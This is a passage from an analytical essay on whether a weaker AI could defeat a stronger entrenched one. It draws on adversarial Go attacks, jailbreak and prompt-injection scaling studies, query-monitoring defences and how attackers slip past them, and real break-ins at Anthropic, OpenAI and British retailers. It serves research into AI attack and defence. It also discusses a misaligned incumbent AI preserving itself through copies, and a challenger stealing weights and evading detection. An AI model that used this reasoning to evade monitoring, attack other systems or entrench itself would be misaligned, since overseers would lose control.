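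The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses repeated attempts by language models to solve problems. The chance that every attempt fails on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts. The average of this chance across problems of unequal difficulty can shrink much more slowly, because the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures.

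Attempts can also change p. The Go adversary won almost no games at first and learned from its losses. GamesBeat reported that the first human win in OpenAI's Arena took 459 games. If the AI's chance of losing had been 0.6% in every game, its overall loss rate at the event, a wait that long would happen only about 7% of the time. This weakly suggests that players got better as they shared what they had learned. An incumbent that learns from failed attacks would lower p.

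### When failure is dangerous

A challenger may not survive long enough to make many attempts. Suppose each failure gets it eliminated with probability d. An attempt then succeeds with probability p and ends in elimination with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise, the challenger tries again with the same chances as before. Its chance of ever succeeding is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of elimination after a failure (d) | Chance of ever succeeding if p = 1% | Chance of ever succeeding if p = 10% |
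|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

When p is 1% and d is 50%, the contest lasts only about two attempts on average, so being able to try again helps the challenger very little. With d still at 50%, the challenger would need a p of about 33% to have an even chance of winning.

An exploit that worked in 6.1% of attempts, as the Go adversary's did against Leela Zero, would give the challenger about a 12% chance at the same level of danger. One that worked in 97%, as the adversary's did against KataGo, would give it more than a 98% chance. But the adversary lost practically every game at the start of its training, so it would have been eliminated long before it developed that exploit. A challenger in this position has to search where failure is safe and attack the incumbent only once the exploit is reliable.

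Other challengers might continue after one is eliminated, but their chances could be worse because the incumbent would already have faced an attack.

### Defences that watch for probing

The danger of a failed attempt depends partly on whether the incumbent notices it. Researchers have built defences that try to detect probing, mostly for image classifiers that people can query online. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier typically submits many slightly different versions of one image to learn which changes push the classifier towards a mistake. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed recording past queries so that the defender can recognise such a sequence, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

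Defences of this kind usually reduce each query to a compact summary and raise an alarm if it is too similar to an earlier one. *Blacklight* (2020) computes short codes for many overlapping pieces of each image and counts how many match those of a previous image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences such as Blacklight have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Similar methods can detect attempts to imitate a model using its answers, which also often involve many similar queries.

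Results vary a lot between defences. *MalProtect* (2023) tested attacks that hide malware from machine-learning detectors. Without query tracking, the attacks evaded detection more than 70% of the time on average. Against earlier tracking defences, they still usually succeeded at least 60% of the time. Against the paper's new defence, they succeeded about 18% of the time at most.

Attackers can adapt to defences that monitor their queries. Chen and colleagues themselves introduced a class of attacks designed to get around defences like theirs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adjust the size and direction of their changes so that no two queries look similar enough to raise an alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts if the defence tracks each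 account separately. Making the defence more sensitive risks false alarms, because harmless queries can also resemble one another, as successive stills from a security camera do.

Pang and colleagues note that query tracking can't detect their attack on robots, because the attacker never queries the target. A defender would have to recognise the patch or notice the robot misbehaving.

An incumbent could also change its behaviour while an attacker was still probing it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests this defence but does not test it. Developers can make changes quickly, as OpenAI did with its 2017 Dota bot. When a new version played the start of each game badly, OpenAI used an older version for that phase alone, and finished the switch twenty minutes before a professional arrived to play the bot. An entrenched AI might make such changes without human help, though it would also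 have to spread them to all its parts.

### Can practice in simulation replace live trials?

An exact copy of the incumbent would restore all four conditions. The challenger could freeze the copy, query it and attack it millions of times without risk, much as the Go researchers did with KataGo. But the incumbent might have changed since it was copied, or might behave differently in its real surroundings, where it would have information and monitoring that the simulation lacked.

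Without a copy of the incumbent, the challenger would have to model a system stronger than itself. It couldn't expect to predict everything the incumbent would do, since a Go player who could always predict a stronger player's moves could play those moves and be equally strong. But an exploit may need only a rough prediction. The cyclic adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits while predicting KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search at all.

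Wang and colleagues also examined 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. The adversary lost nine, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move in two with 10 simulated visits, in a third with 100, in a fourth with 10,000 and in the last with 100,000, a tenth of KataGo's actual search.

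The passing trick needed a more accurate model of KataGo than the cyclic attack did. Against KataGo at eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 88% to 15% when it assumed that KataGo did not search. This may be because the passing trick depends on KataGo making one particular move, while the cyclic attack exploits a misjudgement that lasts for many moves.

A simulation might also lack the flaw that the challenger needs. Ordinary games contain few threatened loops, so an imitation of KataGo trained only on such games might not misjudge the loops in the same way. The imitation could also have different flaws, and the challenger might perfect an attack that works only on the imitation. This would be hard to discover without a live attempt. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered image will fool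 a model that the attacker has never tested.

An exploit practiced on one opponent may be more likely to work against the real target if the attacker understands why it works. Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the cyclic attack from game records, could adjust the plan to Leela Zero's replies as well as KataGo's, whereas the adversary program kept predicting KataGo's moves when it played other programs.

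## Do weaker language models succeed against stronger ones?

Language models allow a broader test than any one game because researchers can pit dozens of them against one another and score each one's capability. In most of these tests, an attacker tries to get a target to break its safety rules. Researchers call this a jailbreak when the attacker talks to the target directly. Other tests use prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in what the target reads.

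### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open models, and the researchers first removed their safety training so that the models wouldn't refuse to take part. The attackers used four automated jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The researchers recorded the success rate of the best method for each pairing.

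The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Targets' vulnerability fell gradually as their scores rose to about 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and rapidly above that.

To combine the two scores into one capability gap, the researchers used the function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the gap is

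δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

For each target, they then fitted the line

logit(success rate) = kδ + b

This line becomes an S-shaped curve when the success rate is plotted as a percentage. The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal capability. The median line across targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, predicts that an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against an equally capable target. An attacker that scores 62% should succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%. If the two models swap roles, the predicted rate falls to 9%.

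At the widest gaps, where δ was below −3.5, no attacker succeeded on more than 20% of requests. A gap of that size separates a model that scores 15% on the exam from one that scores about 85%. But the experiment used only 50 requests per pairing, so it could easily have missed an attack that works once in several hundred.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the median line to forecast how human testers will do against future models. Assuming the human would score 89.8% on the exam, they predicted success on 11% of requests against a model that scores 95%, and on 2% against one that scores 98%. The forecast also assumes that people attack much as the four automated methods do and don't improve. They acknowledge that people learn from each exploit and reuse it elsewhere, as Go players did with the cyclic attack.

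The three Llama 2 models and the smallest of the first Llama 3 models, all from Meta, did not fit the curve. They resisted even attackers far more capable than themselves. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training was responsible. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models fit the curve. The curve therefore partly reflects how much safety training developers gave their models, and an incumbent could be much harder to attack than its general ability suggests.

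### Training a small model to attack

According to the curve, a much weaker attacker should nearly always fail, yet a beginner-level Go program won 97% of its games against KataGo. One likely reason is that the Go program had trained against KataGo. The attackers in the jailbreak study had not trained against their targets and seem to have relied on general persuasiveness. Their success correlated more strongly with exam scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve might not hold for a weak model trained specifically to attack.

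In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to attack stronger models. Its main targets were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. They tested it on 560 prompt injection cases in simulated environments. When they trained the attacker directly against either target, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from.

The Go researchers had faced the same problem, and a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents solved it here too. After training against an easier model, then Luna, then Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Without Luna in the curriculum, it succeeded in only 1.6% of cases against Terra. The attacker that skipped Luna failed its first 1,800 training tries against Terra, whereas the one that had practised on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of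 tries at the start. A challenger might therefore need a series of practice targets, each of which it can sometimes beat using what it learned from the one before.

The researchers then tried the finished attacker on models it had never met.

| Target | In the attacker's training? | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
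| DeepSeek v4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with a special defence | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 7.3% |

The language model attacker carried over to new targets much better than the Go adversary, which won at most 6.1% of its games against programs it had not trained on. Language models may share more weaknesses than Go programs do, or it may be easier to cause a single lapse in a language model than to win a game of Go. The attack was weakest against Sol, the most robust GPT-5.6 model, with a success rate of 7.3%. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so this figure doesn't show how well an attacker trained against it would do.

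Other experiments have found that attacks transfer. *There are Levels to It* (2025) reports that an attacker trained against an open model with 8 billion parameters also succeeded against larger and closed models. But the models' strength also affects transfer. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on a model with 70 billion parameters worked on an 8-billion-parameter model 92% of the time within four tries, while attacks developed on smaller models did much worse against one with 120 billion, so an attacker that practises only on weak models may not be prepared for a strong one.

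As with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, more tries helped the small attacker less than they would have if the tries had been independent. Its chance of success against Terra was 18.3% per try, so ten independent tries would have given it an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, about twice the actual figure.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found that with the same number of queries, an attacker succeeded more often when it could see the target's responses and revise its attack than when it made independent attempts.

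That paper is mainly about OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker that trained at the same time as its targets, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a contest. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and rewarded a varied group of defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red kept finding new strategies as the defenders improved. It found more successful attacks than human testers, and its attacks reliably succeeded against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.

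GPT-Red, however, started as a strong reasoning model, and its training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust, a role similar to that of the exploiter agents in AlphaStar's league. If OpenAI used GPT-Red in training the whole GPT-5.6 family, the 4-billion-parameter attacker broke two models that a far stronger attacker had already helped to harden.

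### Are newer models harder to attack?

Among leading models, capability is a poor guide to robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models. Overall, capability and robustness were only weakly correlated.

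This doesn't necessarily contradict the capability-gap curve, which covers a much wider range of models. Among models of similar ability, differences in safety training could easily matter more than differences in exam scores. Successful attacks also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

A newer version of a model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using open models with 27 or 32 billion parameters as attackers. The attackers used the same two methods on all three targets, one that adapts to the target's replies and one that makes a single attempt at persuasion. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four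 of five judge models rated the response harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success when the model responded, adaptive method | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success when the model responded, single persuasion attempt | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, Fable 5. Part of the difference arose because Fable 5 didn't reply to nearly half of the attempts. When it did reply, the adaptive method succeeded against it almost as often as against Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 did resist persuasion, and Fable 5.1 had lost most of that resistance.

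The comparison has a significant flaw because Franco used a newer attacker against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models. If the newer attacker was better, Fable 5.1 would look worse than it is. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change but not its size. But on requests involving child safety, the adaptive method succeeded only about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which a better attacker can't easily explain. The update seems to have removed some weaknesses and introduced others.

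The ranking also depends on how success is judged. Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold, but if one or two votes out of five had been enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would have come last instead of Fable 5.1. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to the same responses and found that the choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Small differences between models in such studies are therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

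An attack can also keep working after an update meant to stop it. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.3 was better than version 1.2 at resisting prompt injection. Yin and colleagues trained their small attacker further against version 1.2, which raised its success rate within ten tries to 82.3%. Without more training, the attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases against version 1.3.

### Size and thinking time

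Size alone does not reliably protect a model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple classification tasks. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But in spam detection, making a model more than 50 times larger made it easier to fool.

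Training on examples of attacks helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But each time the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep its success rate at 2%.

That advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, large enough models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. Even if attackers keep their advantage, it might not be enough for a challenger, since an entrenched incumbent could have thousands of times more computing power for defence.

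Larger models can also take more computation to break, yet be broken about as often in the end. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models from one family with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Breaking the larger ones took up to 20 times as much computation with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but the final success rates were similar. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) even found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust to one type of attack, which tampers with a model's reasoning.

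Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has had clearer benefits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. On tasks with an unambiguous right answer, the attackers' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. But on requests for harmful information, where it can be unclear what the rules forbid, attackers kept succeeding within a few tries however long the models reasoned.

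The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest, so the benefit of longer reasoning did not grow steadily.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar pattern in open models, which generally resisted prompt injection better with more reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain this. It also found that the benefit Zaremba and colleagues reported fades when attackers can use the model's internal workings or send it images.

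Extra reasoning did little to protect Terra from the trained attacker. The attacker's success rate within ten tries was 48.4% when Terra used low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. KataGo likewise still lost most of its games when it searched far more positions. In both cases, the attacker had learned to exploit a misjudgement that extra reasoning or search often failed to correct.

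### What a successful attack achieves

Getting a model to break its rules is much easier than defeating it. The targets in these tests were meant to help a user within certain limits, and most had no goal that conflicted with the attacker's. They could refuse, but they couldn't retaliate, cut the attacker off or repair themselves between attempts. A jailbreak also leaves the model's weights and its other copies unchanged, and the next conversation starts afresh.

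A prompt injection comes closer to winning a contest, because it can make an agent act against its user. But the agent often still does its job. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 75% of its users' tasks while under attack. The attackers in the public competition also had unusually good information, since they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attackers' success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one message.

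A misaligned incumbent might not have safety rules worth breaking, so a challenger would have to make it act against its own goals. In the public competition, the harmful actions were always related to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an important email as read while sorting a user's inbox. An agent that falls for this has failed to protect someone else's interests. Tricking it into giving up something it was trying to keep for itself might be much harder.

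## What do break-ins by poorly resourced intruders show?

Companies that get hacked resemble an incumbent more closely than the models in jailbreak tests do, because they are guarding their own money and secrets, they can shut an intruder out and repair the damage, and many are much richer than their intruders. Some of the intruders, Lapsus$ and the groups that attacked British retailers in 2025, were criminals. Others, Cathedral and Hacktron, are security firms that broke into AI companies under programmes inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses.

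### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loose hacking group with 8 to 10 known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil. Some were teenagers. According to the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. Its victims included some of the best-defended companies in the world.

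Experts often couldn't tell Lapsus$ apart from several similar groups, so the Cyber Safety Review Board studied them together. These groups mostly used tools other people had built. They tricked employees into giving them access, bought stolen passwords from other criminals, and hijacked phone numbers to receive login codes meant for staff. They also got in through phone companies and outsourcing firms that worked for their targets. Once inside, they often found carelessly stored passwords that gave them more access. Lapsus$ did not rely on newly discovered software flaws. Joyce (2023), a member of the Board, describes the techniques as surprisingly cheap and well known in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*.

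Some of the groups used cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier targets to buy access to new ones.

Lapsus$ stole source code and demanded payment, but it rarely followed up before moving to another target. Some of its attempts failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the most resilient organisations had several layers of defence, used login checks stronger than codes sent by text message, and quickly noticed suspicious account activity. Among the organisations that intruders did enter, those with an established response plan suffered much less. The most effective had a separate way for their security staff to communicate, so that the intruders couldn't listen in.

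Police in several countries eventually caught some of the members. One of them, an 18-year-old from Oxford, leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail (Lanterman, 2023). By the time the Board reported, Lapsus$ no longer seemed to be active under that name, although its members may have joined other groups.

### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op

Lapsus$ mostly stole things, but in April 2025 intruders at Marks and Spencer (M&S), one of Britain's largest retailers, also stopped part of the business from working. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, told a parliamentary committee that July that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. He linked the attack to DragonForce, a criminal operation that supplies ransomware to other hackers for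 a share of the proceeds.

M&S stopped taking online orders for 46 days, and some of its shops ran short of food. The intruders took customers' contact details and order histories, but no usable card details. M&S initially expected to lose about £300 million, roughly a third of its profit for the previous year. It brought its systems back in stages and received £100 million from insurers. In the half-year that included the attack, its adjusted profit fell by more than half, to £184 million, but it never came close to going out of business.

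The Co-op, a supermarket chain owned by its members, suffered a similar attack within days. It disconnected its systems, which seems to have stopped the intruders from locking them. The intruders still copied the personal details of all 6.5 million members, and the Co-op later estimated it had lost £206 million in sales. In July, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 on suspicion of involvement in the attacks on the retailers.

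### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. A retailer might be an easy target because computer security isn't its main business, but Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and has strong reasons to protect them.

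*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Cathedral said the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the break-in but said it was limited to some of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The fullest version of its account is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post's coverage. The exposed systems held business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the source code of its AI systems, or the models' weights.

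Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into its own software, and turned to the outside suppliers' software only after failing. The 12-hour figure may therefore leave out those days.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

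The two companies disagree about what the break-in meant. Cathedral's draft report described a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules, and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

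Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's request and concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that connections to outside software are a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

If Cathedral did hold back, what it left untouched is weak evidence of what a hostile intruder could have reached. Its failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are better evidence that some parts of the company were harder to enter, although that evidence comes from Anthropic.

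### Three researchers and a rival's model

Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had far fewer resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several services. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems in under 72 hours.

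Hacktron says it compromised several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on July 25, 2026, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Such accounts might contain sensitive work, but taking them over gives an attacker far less than control of OpenAI's models or computing power. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the attack was part of a bug-hunting programme. The researchers therefore had good reason to report what they found and no reason to cause damage.

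### In what sense were the intruders weaker?

All of these groups were tiny compared with their victims, but none relied only on its own abilities. Lapsus$ bought passwords, and the M&S attackers apparently used someone else's ransomware. Hacktron's three researchers used a model built by one of the world's leading AI companies.

Cathedral was not poor either, although an unnamed US official called its founders "a bunch of kids". *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the startup had raised $160 million, that investors valued it at $1.4 billion, and that at least three federal agencies had hired it.

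A challenger might not be able to rely on outside tools and services in this way. If the incumbent controlled most of the world's computing power, it might control them too. Anthropic used this kind of control in 2025, after discovering that hackers were using Claude to attack other organisations. It investigated over the next ten days and banned accounts as it identified them.

The victims' overall strength is also a poor measure of how well they could defend themselves. M&S is good at selling food and clothes, and most of its money and staff go towards that. But it also has to reset passwords for employees who forget them, and it depends on suppliers whose security it can't fully control. An intruder who impersonates an employee has to fool whoever handles the reset request, and the company's billions in sales may do little to help that person spot the trick.

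These break-ins are less surprising than KataGo's losses at Go, the task it was best at, because keeping hackers out was never M&S's main strength. A group of skilled hackers may be better at breaking into a large company than the company is at stopping them, which would make the hackers the stronger side in the relevant contest.

An AI incumbent might be much harder to break into. It could watch every login without getting tired, and it might have no employees for an intruder to deceive. But it would probably still depend on something it didn't build or couldn't fully inspect, such as older software, equipment from human suppliers, or other AI systems. Cathedral's route into Anthropic is the most relevant of the four cases because it bypassed the systems Anthropic built itself.

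### The attempts that nobody reports

Four successes don't show how often such attacks succeed. Companies rarely announce attacks they have stopped, and hackers have little reason to publicise their failures. In the spring of 2025 Harrods, the London department store, did announce attempts to get into its systems, but the attacks on M&S and the Co-op were already in the news by then.

A record of successes can be misleading. Suppose 50 small groups each attack the same 40 companies, and each attack independently has a 2% chance of success. The 2,000 attacks will produce about 40 break-ins. Each group has a 55% chance of getting into at least one company (1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55), and each company has a 64% chance that at least one group will get in (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64).

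In this example, most of the groups (55%) succeed somewhere and most of the companies (64%) get hacked, even though each group has only a 2% chance against any particular company. A challenger has only one incumbent to attack and can't move on to an easier target, as Lapsus$ could, so its chances are closer to 2% than to 55%. If there were many challengers, the 64% would be more relevant, as long as the incumbent didn't learn from the early attacks.

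Lapsus$ is unusual because it announced its attacks on a public channel with tens of thousands of followers, where it also held polls on whom to attack next. Quieter groups leave much less evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board approached only victims that had already spoken publicly, and some of them declined to take part.

Successful break-ins can also go unreported. The Board complained that companies chronically underreport incidents, and nobody can report a break-in they never detect. We therefore can't determine the true success rate from the visible record, or assume that it is lower than the record suggests.

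The campaign that Anthropic interrupted in 2025 is a rare case with a known number of targets. The hackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, attacked roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in what Anthropic called "a small number of cases". Anthropic could presumably count the failures because the hackers were using its product. The hackers were not poorly resourced, but Anthropic warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks (Smith, 2025).

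### What the statistics count

The weaknesses in the four cases above are common. Verizon, an American telecoms company, analysed 22,052 security incidents for the 2025 edition of its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In 12,195 of them, someone gained access to data without permission. About 60% of these breaches involved a human action, such as an employee falling for a trick or making a mistake. Some 30% involved a third party such as a supplier, double the previous year's share.

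Verizon's totals leave out most attempts that a company's defences block automatically, so the 55% they yield is not a success rate. An attack enters the data only if somebody notices it, treats it as an incident, and shares a record of it with Verizon.

Surveys can include companies that have no breach or attack to report. In the British government's 2025 survey, 43% of businesses and 74% of large businesses had noticed a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months. But the survey counts fraudulent emails even if nobody falls for them, so these figures are much higher than the rate of successful break-ins.

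Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures how long intruders stay inside a network before anyone notices. In the 2024 cases it investigated, the median was 11 days, compared with 416 days in 2011. Part of this drop may be due to ransomware groups announcing themselves when they demand money, rather than to better defences. The median was 5 days when the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, and 26 days when the victim learned of it from another outside party, such as the police. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden could probably expect to have more than 11 days.

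Few break-ins are severe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. It classed 204 as nationally significant, and 18 of these as highly significant, meaning they seriously affected government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. Organisations are more likely to ask a national agency for help when an attack is serious, so the share of all break-ins that are highly significant must be far lower than 18 in 429.

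None of these figures shows how often a small group succeeds against a large organisation. To calculate that, we would need to know how many such groups exist and how many attacks they attempt, including those nobody noticed. The statistics also don't separate teenagers with borrowed tools from professional criminals or governments. They mostly cover attacks from before AI agents could do much of the work of an attack, so small groups may be getting in more often now.

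### Getting in and bringing down

The evidence supports the claim that small groups regularly get into large, well-defended organisations. It gives much less support to the claim that they can destroy those organisations. M&S, the Co-op, Anthropic and OpenAI all survived, but four cases alone are too few to show that break-ins rarely destroy their victims. Even if one break-in in five did, all four victims would survive about 41% of the time.

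A better reason to think such destruction is rare is that we would know if small groups of hackers often put large organisations out of business for good. Most failed attacks and many successful ones, such as thefts of files, stay secret, but a large company can't hide its own collapse.

Smaller companies do sometimes collapse after an attack. KNP Logistics, a British haulage group, went into administration in September 2023, about three months after a ransomware attack, and around 730 people lost their jobs. Its administrators said the attack had damaged its finances and prevented it from raising money. They also cited difficult market conditions, so the company may already have been struggling before the attack. A weaker AI might similarly have a better chance against a stronger one that was already under pressure from something else.

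Large organisations recover partly because intruders can reach only some of what they depend on. M&S still had its shops, staff, suppliers and money while its website was down. It also had outside help, including insurers who covered part of its losses. An AI incumbent might have none of that help, and more of what it needed to survive would be stored on computers. But it could keep copies of itself in many places, which would protect it unless they all shared the same flaw.

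### Intruders who don't want to destroy

Destruction may be rare more because hackers don't want it than because they can't cause it. Researchers think the groups in the Cyber Safety Review Board's review mainly wanted money, although Lapsus$ also seems to have wanted attention and amusement, and sometimes had political aims. Hackers who demand a ransom need the victim to survive long enough to pay it, and those who sell stolen data gain nothing from the victim's collapse. Cathedral and Hacktron were working under rules that presumably forbade damage. A challenger trying to remove an incumbent would have no reason to hold back.

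Many of the intruders that the Board studied gained administrator rights, which would often have let them delete far more than they stole. Some also switched off security software. Most of them never tried to do as much damage as they could, so we can't tell how much was possible.

Ransomware attacks are a partial test, since the attackers want to cause enough disruption to make the victim pay. The M&S attackers had a motive to keep as much of the business offline as possible, for as long as possible. The attack cost M&S hundreds of millions of pounds, but the company recovered. However, the attackers needed M&S to believe that paying would get its systems back, so they had less reason to cause irreversible damage.

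Trying to destroy a victim would also make an attack harder in some ways. An intruder can steal a file by reaching a single copy, but destroying it for good means finding every copy, including backups that may not be connected to the network. Deleting data also tends to attract attention, which gives the victim a chance to disconnect whatever is left, as the Co-op did before its intruders could finish.

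A challenger could still gain a lot from a break-in that destroyed nothing if it stole a copy of the incumbent's weights to practise on. Criminal groups already use what they take from one break-in to prepare others. In the Cathedral case, however, Anthropic says the intruders never reached the weights.

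## What does finding an exploit cost, compared with building the strong system?

If finding an exploit took as many resources as building the incumbent, a challenger might as well use them to become equally strong. What matters is therefore the ratio

cost ratio = resources needed to find a working exploit / resources needed to build the system it beats

For trained programs, the main resource is computation. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that an attack using 100% of the computation spent training the target is no achievement, because an attacker who simply repeated that training would win half the games. The Go researchers measured computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip.

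### The Go attacks

Some adversaries started from an earlier adversary. For these, the table lists the new computation separately, but the compute ratio uses the total, which includes the computation used for the earlier adversary.

| Attack | Target | Total GPU-days | New GPU-days | Cost ratio | Win rate (target's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | KataGo, June 2022 | 20 | 20 | 0.13% | 99.9% (no search) |
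| Original cyclic attack | KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 14% | 97% (4,096) |
| Retrained cyclic attack | KataGo, May 2023 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,861 | 1,697 | 6% | 91% (512) |
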